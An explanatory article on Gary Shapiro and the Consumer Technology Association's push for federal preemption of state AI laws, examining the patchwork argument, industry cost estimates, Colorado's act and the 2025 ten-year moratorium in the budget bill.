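# Gary Shapiro's campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

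## Who is Gary Shapiro, and what does he want Congress to do?

Gary Shapiro is an American executive who ran the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) from 1991 to 2026. CTA is the US consumer technology industry's trade group and owns the CES trade show. Since 2023, he and CTA have asked Congress for national rules on artificial intelligence that would preempt, or displace, the AI laws of individual states. The campaign calls state AI laws that differ or conflict a "patchwork". In advice to the White House in March 2025, CTA pointed to laws in Utah, Colorado and California as early parts of that patchwork.

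Shapiro came to the industry in 1978 as a law student, working for a firm that represented part of the Electronic Industries Association, then CTA's parent body. He went in-house in 1981, rose to general counsel and took charge of what is now CTA in 1991, according to the Consumer Technology Association (2026). CTA credits him with a leading part in the Betamax case, in which the Supreme Court allowed home video recording, and in the fight over SOPA and PIPA, two anti-piracy bills that Congress shelved in 2012. He has spent much of his career opposing restrictions on new products, and he treats AI as the next case. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro (2023) told a Senate forum that American governments of both parties had rejected "calls by legacy industries" for laws that would impede innovation.

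Shapiro became executive chair of CTA on 1 January 2026, and Kinsey Fabrizio, already its president, succeeded him as chief executive on 1 May. Shapiro still leads the board and remains a spokesperson, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *CTA Names Kinsey Fabrizio CEO as Gary Shapiro Shifts to Executive Chair* (2026). So the campaign reaches Congress and the White House through Shapiro's statements, Fabrizio's testimony and filings that CTA's policy staff sign, and the requests they contain sometimes differ slightly.

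In 2025 CTA said it had more than 1,200 member companies, 80% of them startups or small and mid-sized businesses. The rest include some of the largest firms in AI, such as Google and Microsoft, whose work the March 2025 filing cites as examples of how members use the technology. CTA's filings on AI don't list its members, so they don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta belong.

The 80% is a share of companies, so it doesn't show who pays the dues or steers the policy. It has also stayed oddly constant across different membership totals. The World Economic Forum's *Consumer Technology Association (CTA)*, an older profile, gives 80% of more than 2,200 companies, and Shapiro gave 80% of 1,300 in 2023. By mid-2026 CTA's home page claimed "1100+" members, though part of the fall may be a change in counting, because CTA has reorganised its membership categories. When CTA speaks for startups,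 it does speak for most of its members by number, but it also represents companies that would prefer not to comply with fifty sets of rules even though they can afford to.

### What preemption means

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 primer, *Federal Preemption*, distinguishes two ways federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute that federal law displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

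Implied preemption has two branches. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. Conflict preemption, according to the Congressional Research Service, applies where nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems.

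In preemption doctrine, "conflict" means conflict with federal law. The campaign mostly uses the word for state laws that clash with each other, but those clashes raise no preemption question. Shapiro needs Congress because, without a federal AI statute, courts have little federal law to enforce against state AI laws.

A preemptive statute can work as a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, cites the Clean Water Act, under which states may not allow dirtier water than the federal standard but may require cleaner water. Duke University (2022) describes drafting such a law by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause that protects stricter state laws. Ceiling preemption also bars states from setting stricter rules. Federal rules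 on medicines and medical devices often work this way, so that a manufacturer can sell one product with one label nationwide.

Shapiro wants Congress to set national rules that states cannot add to. In 2023 he told senators that a federal privacy standard which "allows states to add additional requirements will confuse consumers and developers". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has taken at least as strong a position on AI, although its wording has changed. *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, a two-page CTA summary from 2024, calls for federal law to preempt "all state and local regulations regarding AI". In March 2025 CTA asked for preemption of "conflicting or inconsistent" state laws. By October 2025 it was targeting state laws that put "conflicting and overburdensome obligations" on AI development. The three wordings differ in scope. For example, a state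 law that is strict but conflicts with nothing would be preempted under the 2024 wording, but might survive under the March 2025 wording.

### A standard, or a freeze

CTA asks Congress for two things and tends not to distinguish between them. One is a national standard, in which Congress passes AI rules that override the states'. The other is a freeze, in which Congress first stops the states from regulating AI and may or may not write national rules later.

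Shapiro first called for a national standard. In April 2024, he urged Congress to pass "appropriate, effective, and preemptive national rules for AI" in the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules*. That July, in comments titled *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), CTA asked the Justice Department to encourage states to "defer to federal approaches". There was little federal AI law to defer to, so this was already a mild version of a freeze.

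By the summer of 2025, CTA was making both requests openly. *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (Consumer Technology Association, 2025) reports that CTA staff had called on Congress to pause the "flurry of state-level bills" and had advocated a national AI policy. On 17 September, in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, Fabrizio (2025) urged a House subcommittee to adopt a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, to give Congress time to set up a national framework. Eleven weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strike such a moratorium from a budget bill.

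That moratorium was express preemption without accompanying federal AI rules. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who are sympathetic to the idea, answer the charge of "preemption without protection" in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They argue that technology-neutral laws, which apply to conduct such as fraud or discrimination whether or not anyone used AI, would have stayed in force. They also cite two precedents, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which both cleared away state measures without putting a new regulatory regime in their place.

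The tax precedent is less reassuring than they suggest if a moratorium is supposed to be temporary. Congress first passed the ban on internet access taxes as a temporary measure, kept renewing it, and made it permanent in 2016. That may have been good tax policy, but Fabrizio presented the AI freeze as time for Congress to write a framework, and the tax freeze became the policy itself.

Proof that fifty sets of rules cost companies money supports the request for one set, but it isn't enough to justify the request for none in the meantime. Justifying that gap also requires believing that Congress would follow through, or that existing law can handle whatever goes wrong during the wait. Once Congress has stopped the states, companies also have most of what they wanted and less reason to help pass anything else.

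### The standard CTA would accept

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) announced its national AI policy framework in September 2023 in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards* (2023). Shapiro described the framework to the senators that November and dated the document itself to October. CTA wrote it with its member companies and based it on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

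On paper, the proposal contains more regulation than talk of a freeze would suggest. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, would have to adopt a governance framework with procedures to "map, measure, manage, and govern" AI risks. High-risk systems would carry further duties. The Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024) adds some detail. It describes a third group, "implementers", who are end users who build a system's outputs into their own work, and gives them duties in high-risk uses as well. It also says developers should tell deployers whether they have tested a system for accuracy, robustness and unintended bias.

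In exchange, companies would get a safe harbour. As Shapiro described it, a company would receive legal protection if it was certified as complying with an accepted risk-management standard, and it could certify itself. This considerably weakens the mandate, because the company that owes the duty also decides whether it has met it. Self-certification can work if somebody checks the certificates and punishes false ones, but Shapiro did not say who would do this.

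Two years later Fabrizio summarised the framework under three headings. The first was guardrails for transparency, accountability and safety, with "baseline expectations" for explainability, documentation and testing. The second was flexibility, which she described as principles in place of "prescriptive checklists". The third was limits on liability, to protect AI companies from "opportunistic or speculative lawsuits". She separately asked for a federal privacy law.

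"Expectations" is softer than "require", the word used in the 2024 summary, and the change appears to go beyond wording. In March 2025 the Consumer Technology Association advised the new Trump administration to put self-regulation and established industry standards first, and to consider regulation only when "absolutely necessary", after a rigorous cost-benefit analysis. The same filing still recommended the principles of the 2023 framework. CTA has not withdrawn the mandatory parts, but it no longer presents them first.

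The fullest recent statement of what the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wants is a 22-page filing of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked which rules were holding AI back. In it, CTA still asked the office to recommend preemptive federal laws and "to formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws". CTA also wrote that companies that align with NIST's AI and cybersecurity frameworks "should be deemed compliant for AI governance purposes". It asked the administration to revise the AI framework to match its own priorities, and called this urgent because state bills increasingly cite the framework as a baseline. If both proposals were adopted, legal protection would depend on following a document that the administration had just rewritten at the industry's request.

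In its October filing, CTA proposed holding a party responsible only where the harm is "clearly linked" to its actions and to foreseeable risks within its control. Companies that follow recognised standards would also have a defence. CTA's policy staff justified these protections by writing that "existing liability doctrines have not kept pace". A month earlier, Fabrizio had argued for protection from lawsuits on conflicting grounds, telling the House that American product liability law was strong and "uniquely adaptable" to AI. Shapiro had told the Senate much the same in 2023.

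The privacy law in the filing would preempt state laws and include no private right of action, so public authorities would enforce it and individuals could not sue under it. CTA also asked the administration to dissolve or sunset the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, because it said their status had become unclear. In February 2024, CTA had cited the same commitments to NIST as evidence that the industry was already dealing with AI-generated fakes.

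### What CTA has not specified

Neither CTA's summary of the framework nor Shapiro's and Fabrizio's accounts of it name an agency to enforce it or a penalty for ignoring it. The October filing mentions the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, chiefly to ask it to focus on intentional misuse and deception and to go easy on "good-faith, standards-aligned development". CTA told NIST in 2024 that audits can be useful, but it preferred to let companies assess themselves and keep the results private.

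In *CTA Announces Support for the CREATE AI Act* (2024), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also welcomed S.3312, a separate Senate bill with more regulatory provisions. The text published by the U.S. Congress has sections on transparency reports for "high-impact" systems, risk assessment and certification for "critical-impact" systems, and enforcement. Welcoming a bill commits a trade group to very little, but it does suggest that CTA could accept a federal statute with some enforcement.

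The larger gap concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, and the severe harms those models might make possible. In its 2024 comments, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) did support NIST guidance on testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. It also saw a consensus that high-risk systems should go through red-team testing, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws, before release. Its March 2025 filing recommended better measurement of frontier models' abilities in areas related to national security, and "narrowly tailored requirements" for models with those abilities, but did not say what the requirements would be. The same filing argued that new rules should address specific uses rather than apply broadly to AI systems or models. That approach works well enough for hiring software but rather badly for a model that could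 help someone build a weapon, because the danger comes from the model's abilities, whatever product it is in.

By October 2025, CTA cited frontier models in its case for preemption only as one of the areas where states were fragmenting the rules. In its filing, CTA said that any mandatory testing before release should be done by the country where the company is based, but it did not say whether the United States should require such testing. This omission would matter less if the federal law were a floor, since states could then require testing themselves. Under the ceiling in CTA's 2024 summary, the federal law would override a state's safety rules for frontier developers even if it had nothing to replace them.

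## Does the patchwork argument hold up?

Shapiro set out the argument most fully in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 24 June 2025 (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). He wrote that states and localities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many of them "overlapping, inconsistent, or outright contradictory". He argued that compliance would cost startups so much that some products would never reach the market, that this would protect large incumbents, and that China, with its centralised strategy, would gain. He also cited the 1990s as a precedent, when by his account Congress preempted patchwork regulation of the internet and America went on to lead the digital revolution.

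In *Trump gets it right on AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner on 12 October 2025, Shapiro repeated parts of this and added a claim about Colorado. He also quoted President Trump's warning that under 50 sets of state laws "the most restrictive one will be the one that rules". That warning is hard to square with the letter's objection to chaos, which is mostly about cost. If the strictest state sets the rule for everybody, companies face one demanding standard, and the objection is about who should decide it. Both objections may be fair, but they need different evidence.

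### Most of the bills fail

In December 2025, CTA's *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership* put the year's totals at more than 1,200 state AI bills introduced and over 100 enacted, or roughly 8%. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, or 11.6%. Wagener is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. His data came from a legislative tracker last updated on 10 July and included only three California laws because that state's legislature finishes later. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws by the end of the year, according to its director's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

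Many of the bills would not have affected technology companies. The most common theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found 210. About 9% had become law. By October, governors had signed eleven bills that directly affected the private sector, and nine more awaited their decision. The count deliberately excludes areas such as criminal law, elections and housing, so a company selling software to landlords would have more bills to track than the count includes. Still, about twenty is a much better measure of the new burden on industry than 1,000.

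*Halfway Through 2026* (2026), published on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, reported more than 1,300 AI bills for 2026. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 a year earlier, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Dividing 109 by 1,300 again gives about 8%, though the two counts use different definitions and California's legislative session had not ended.

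The campaign can reasonably answer that laws accumulate. The New York University centre counted 107 in 2024, which brings its total for two and a half years to 375, and a company has to check all of them even if most turn out not to matter. Many of them don't. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that a large group of the 2024 laws dealt with sexual deepfakes and political advertising, and that others set up study bodies or research programmes.

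### Different is not the same as contradictory

State AI laws more often differ than contradict each other. A company can obey two laws that differ, but it has to do two things where it would rather do one. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the "much-feared chaos" of conflicting state rules had not arrived, because most states had regulated particular uses of AI in fields they already governed. Most of the laws on chatbots and frontier models passed after that, so their conclusion needs checking against newer laws.

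Take a firm of 20 people that sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in every state, and leave aside city rules such as New York's on bias audits. At least four states have enacted rules that matter to it:

- Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in discriminatory ways, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* notes. The amendment took effect in January 2026. It binds the firm's customers, who will want assurances in their contracts.
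- Texas confirmed that existing discrimination law covers AI and banned using AI intentionally to violate constitutional rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, according to the National Law Review.
- California issued rules on automated decisions under its privacy law in September 2025. They cover employment and give people a right to opt out of some automated processing. The privacy law exempts many small businesses, so these rules too may reach the firm mainly through its customers.
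- Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act starts in January 2027 and relies on notice and disclosure.

The duties differ in who owes them, whether intent matters and whether an applicant can refuse the software. No single state is strictest on every point. But the firm could build one product that tests for discriminatory results, tells every applicant that software is involved and offers a human alternative. That product would meet most of the four states' requirements, and none of the duties appears to forbid what another requires. The firm would still need separate notices and records, and a lawyer to check them.

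Legal costs are the strongest part of Shapiro's case. Paying a lawyer to read four laws costs a firm of 20 people about as much as a firm of 20,000, so the small firm pays far more per employee. Changes to the laws add to the cost. A firm preparing for Colorado's act would have worked towards February 2026, then June 2026, and then had to start on a different law. Trump's point also applies, since the firm will probably sell employers in Texas a product it designed for California. Texans may reasonably resent that, but it means the firm isn't building a separate product for each state.

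A startup making a conversational chatbot would have much more to complain about. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, gives the best version of the patchwork argument, and chatbots are its best example. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. By Engine's account, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain the model.

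Brennen found that most of the 14 chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026 build on two templates, from California and New York, so a company could comply with many of them together. Tennessee's law is harder to accommodate this way because it punishes training. A company can show different warnings in different states, but it usually trains a model once, so a state that punishes training in effect regulates the product everywhere. Complying with the strictest law might then mean not making the product at all. This is a good reason for Congress to address rules on training, but it gives much less support to preempting state rules on hiring or insurance.

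### The frontier laws spare small firms

California, New York and Illinois also regulate frontier developers, and the small-firm argument mostly fails against those laws. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The 20-person hiring firm is far below both thresholds. New York started with somewhat different thresholds but adopted California's language in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 matches it, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to only a handful of actors.

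Two objections deserve some weight. Engine argues that a standard built around the largest models still affects the startups that build on them, presumably because developers pass on costs or restrictions. This is plausible, but Engine doesn't quantify the effect. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed the computing threshold by 2030, compared with about 30 by 2027. The revenue threshold would still exempt small developers from the strictest rules.

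For the companies the laws do cover, the differences look manageable. Before New York amended its law, CCIA complained that New York required safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours and California within 15 days. A company that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared these laws with other bills and international codes and found that all of them require companies to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangers and reduce them. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028, but OpenAI still endorsed the Illinois bill. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favours lighter regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

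Shapiro wrote that the patchwork protects entrenched power, but these three laws put their heaviest duties only on the entrenched companies. The campaign could make a better argument against these laws if it left out startups. Fu and Phillips-Robins think model development is the strongest candidate for federal rules, because it is a national industry with large economies of scale and the federal government has expertise that the states lack.

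### What the patchwork costs

Neither Shapiro's letter nor his article gives a figure for compliance costs, but his allies have offered some. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure measures concern, not costs, and comes from an organisation campaigning on the issue. Crenshaw also cites a projection that California's rules on automated decisions will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. This is more relevant to the argument, but it is the cost of one state's rules, and federal rules with the same content would cost at least as much.

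A study would have to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of differences between state laws to show that the patchwork itself is expensive. It could, for example, measure how much each additional state adds to the costs of firms that already comply with California's rules. None of the campaign's figures does this, and without an independent estimate the size of the problem is a guess. The added cost could be much larger for a chatbot company than for the hiring firm.

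CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion from preemption between 2026 and 2035, which is the most ambitious estimate in the debate.

The smaller part, $39 billion, is savings on professional services that the government buys. CCIA starts from $1.3 trillion of such spending over ten years. Its own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, all of which CCIA counts as lower prices for the government.

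The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and the method used to estimate it is flawed. CCIA takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It adds that gain to the official GDP forecast, labels the result GDP "with federal preemption", and counts 17.3% of the difference as federal revenue. But Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, not of preemption, so CCIA's calculation attributes the entire gain from AI to preemption, as if state laws would otherwise eliminate it. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain, the revenue would be about $112 billion, and if it accounted for a twentieth, about $28 billion.

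CCIA chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect, and slower adoption would reduce tax revenue. But a cautious forecast does not show how much of that effect depends on preemption. In another version of the estimate, Wagener put the total benefit at up to $269 billion, less than half of the $600 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

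### What Colorado's act required

Shapiro wrongly claimed in his October article that Colorado "will soon require large AI platforms to test for every possible harmful use". The state's 2024 act contained no such requirement.

The act, as quoted by Built In, told developers to "use reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. It covered only that kind of harm, and applied to systems used in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers had to document their systems. The act also called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which are written reviews of how a system might discriminate.

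In Shapiro's defence, "reasonably foreseeable" is a hard standard for a general-purpose model with millions of uses, and a nervous lawyer might advise testing for nearly everything. The act was also unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that courts typically impose liability for discrimination after it happens, mostly on the employer or landlord, while Colorado put duties on the developer before anyone had used the software. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. Shapiro was also right that legislators had delayed it by five months.

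The phrase "large AI platforms" is also wrong. The developer's duties depended on what a system was for, not on the size of the company, so the act would have applied directly to the 20-person hiring firm. An accurate description would have supported Shapiro's argument about startups better than the exaggeration did.

Shapiro chose Colorado's act as his example of state excess, but Colorado replaced it before it took effect, and other states did not copy it. NYU CSMaP (2025) reports that all of the dozens of comprehensive algorithmic discrimination bills introduced in 2025 failed. New York's Senate passed such a bill in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, so another state could still enact one.

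### The internet precedent

The letter names one statute from the 1990s, the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The act banned new taxes on internet access and barred states and localities from taxing online commerce twice or taxing it more heavily than other commerce. It did not stop them from regulating internet companies' conduct, and American internet companies grew under the kind of patchwork that Shapiro fears for AI. States later passed their own laws on privacy and consumer protection. California enacted the first law requiring companies to disclose data breaches in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one, with varying definitions and deadlines.

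CCIA makes an argument similar to Shapiro's, citing an internet economy now worth $2.6 trillion a year. This repeats the mistake in the $600 billion estimate, since a ban on some taxes can explain only a small part of the internet economy's growth.

Shapiro wrote of "laws like" the tax act, and Section 230 would have been a better example. The 1996 law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, including under state law, and many people credit it with making social media possible. But it is a federal rule on a defined question, so it is a precedent for giving AI companies a specific protection, if Congress can agree on one, and not for a freeze.

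Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has preempted state law on a new technology, it has typically replaced it with a federal rule. Food companies got uniform nutrition labels in exchange for tough federal requirements that states could enforce. Airline deregulation is closer to what Shapiro wanted, because Congress cut both federal and state controls on fares and routes, but it kept federal safety regulation of aircraft.

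### Would China gain?

Shapiro's letter contrasts China's "unified national investment" with an America slowed by state rules. This contrast is a better argument for a national standard than for a moratorium. He also wrote that the moratorium would ensure that the United States sets the rules for AI, but the moratorium itself set no rules.

The evidence from 2026 poses problems for both sides. American companies faced state laws, and SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found the US lead over China had "all but evaporated". Digital Applied's *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) puts the gap in March at 2.7% on one ranking, in which users vote between models' answers, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on earlier measures. Shapiro could take this as proof that he was right.

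The timing makes that unlikely. By March 2026, Colorado's act had not taken effect, Illinois had not passed its frontier law, and New York's was not due to take effect until January 2027. Laws not yet in force could have slowed American developers only by making them nervous, which is a weak explanation for so large a change.

Supporters of state regulation can't prove much from the good news either. Digital Applied also gives the Index's figure for corporate investment in AI, which rose by 130% in 2025 to $581.7 billion. That total is worldwide, not just American, though it makes it hard to argue that state legislatures were driving investment away from AI as a whole. American models also kept a narrow lead. But nobody knows what investment or model quality would have been without the state laws, and a few giant companies dominate both measures. A startup that gave up on a product because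 of legal costs would hardly show in either. Testing Shapiro's claim about startups would take evidence on firms that delayed a launch, avoided a state or closed, and his campaign has not produced it.

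## What happened to the moratorium that Shapiro asked the Senate to keep?

The moratorium began as subsection (c) of Section 43201 in the House's 2025 budget bill, H.R. 1, better known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The version the House passed would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but most of them would have had no effect until 2035.

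The bill took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by humans. Its definition of an automated decision system was wider, covering any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. A traditional credit-scoring formula appears to fit. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says social media feeds might fit too, which would have put New York's law on addictive feeds for children in doubt.

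The first exception let states enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The second had three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to help people adopt AI. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and apply the same way to comparable non-AI systems. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", which later caused problems.

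### Why the Senate tied it to broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29–24 on 14 May, against united Democratic opposition, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. Republicans then added the criminal exception, which a committee spokesperson told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, would protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on 22 May.

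A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so it attracts proposals that couldn't get 60 votes. The Byrd rule is meant to keep them out by letting any senator object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

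A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" the $500 million for the Commerce Department, but an Illinois hiring law seems unlikely to interfere with the department's purchase of new computers.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His 5 June text added $500 million to BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme, and denied BEAD money to states that enforced AI laws (reproduced in Transparency Coalition, *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*, 2025). It also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. On 23 June, Axios (2025) reported that the parliamentarian had approved a draft that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted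 ten years.

Shapiro wrote to the Senate's leaders the next day. He asked them to preserve "the 10-year moratorium" and did not mention broadband, so his letter described the House's version better than the one then before the Senate. Cruz's committee still quoted the letter among the endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, when it announced that the parliamentarian had cleared the provision a second time.

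According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, Cruz's one-page summary, a state that took none of the Senate bill's new $500 million would not have to pause any AI laws. The bill set aside $25 million of that for negotiating contracts, which left less than $10 million per state on average. If Cruz was right that the pause was voluntary, California could have turned the money down and kept all its AI laws. The pause would then not have ended the patchwork, and the startups in Shapiro's letter would still have faced the laws of any state that refused the money.

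The pause could do what Shapiro wanted only if it threatened a larger sum of money, and its opponents argued that it did. The government had already committed $42.45 billion in BEAD funding to states but had not paid out most of it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the draft put the full amount at risk, including $317 million for Utah.

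In the legal commentary *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) reached a narrower conclusion. A state that accepted some of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money would be at risk mainly if the Commerce Department took back its grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and attached the pause when it paid the money out again. They also thought companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws in breach of the pause.

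Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran BEAD, weakened Cruz's case by writing that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary programme could not have done. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, emphasised this contradiction in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The Center acknowledged that a new draft on 27 June fixed nearly all the drafting problems it had found, but it still saw some risk to the older money.

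### Could states still have protected consumers?

Shapiro's letter assured senators, "States can still act—so long as they do so in technology-neutral ways." His examples were rules on deceptive practices, discrimination and safety risks. Cruz and Obernolte said much the same, and it was probably what they intended.

The House text did not clearly protect ordinary discrimination statutes from the moratorium. Brody (2025) pointed out in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the exception joined its three conditions with "and", so, read literally, a law had to satisfy all three to qualify. An ordinary discrimination statute would fail the first condition because its main purpose is not to promote AI. Cruz's text of 5 June kept the "and".

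A judge might well have rejected this reading, because it makes the protection for general laws almost useless. A judge might also have held that a fraud statute doesn't "regulate" AI. Brody concluded that the moratorium would have blocked state civil law wherever anyone made meaningful use of a computer, which seems further than most courts would go. But Shapiro presented the question as settled, even though companies would have had every reason to litigate it.

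Suppose the courts had agreed with Shapiro. Three state laws, as Haykel describes them, show how much the assurance was worth.

Utah's 2024 AI law requires businesses, in some circumstances, to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. Haykel judged that the moratorium would probably have voided the law because it regulates AI by name. A technology-neutral ban on deception would only partly replace it. Such a ban would cover a company that falsely claimed its chatbot was human, but would be harder to apply to one that didn't disclose that it was using a chatbot.

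The moratorium would probably also have blocked Illinois's amendment on AI in hiring, but the assurance is more accurate in this case because the state's Human Rights Act already prohibited employment discrimination. A rejected applicant could still have sued under the older provisions, but would have lost the right to be told that the employer used AI. Without that notice, the applicant might never have suspected the software.

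Virginia's deepfake law makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation, and also lets the person depicted sue. The criminal part would have survived the House text, which had an exception for criminal penalties. It was in doubt under Cruz's June text, which removed that exception. The right to sue was in doubt under both texts, although a court might have decided that the moratorium didn't cover deepfake laws because they regulate what AI produces and not AI itself.

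Only one part of one of these laws was clearly safe from the moratorium, and only in the House version. States would have kept more control over their own agencies. Haykel thought California's and New Hampshire's laws on government use of AI, the most common subject of state bills that year, were unlikely to be blocked. Rules for frontier developers would have been the least likely to survive. Haykel expected both versions to block measures like New York's frontier bill, and no technology-neutral statute requires a company to publish a safety plan for its AI models. Shapiro listed "safety risks" among the things states could still regulate, but for frontier models that would have meant little more than lawsuits after something had gone wrong.

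### The opposition, and the case for waiting

Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium in a letter in May. They enforce most state consumer protection law, so the moratorium would have directly restricted their work. Cantwell cited them in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), warning that the moratorium would leave Americans vulnerable to "AI-assisted fraud, theft and abuse". Legislators from all 50 states also objected. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) counted 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent among those who signed a joint letter in June. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog. With so many Republicans opposed, the dispute was as much between Washington and the states as between the parties.

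Child-safety groups also objected to the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that it would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Brown and O'Brien (2025) quote her letter in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, along with Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and objected that the proposal offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

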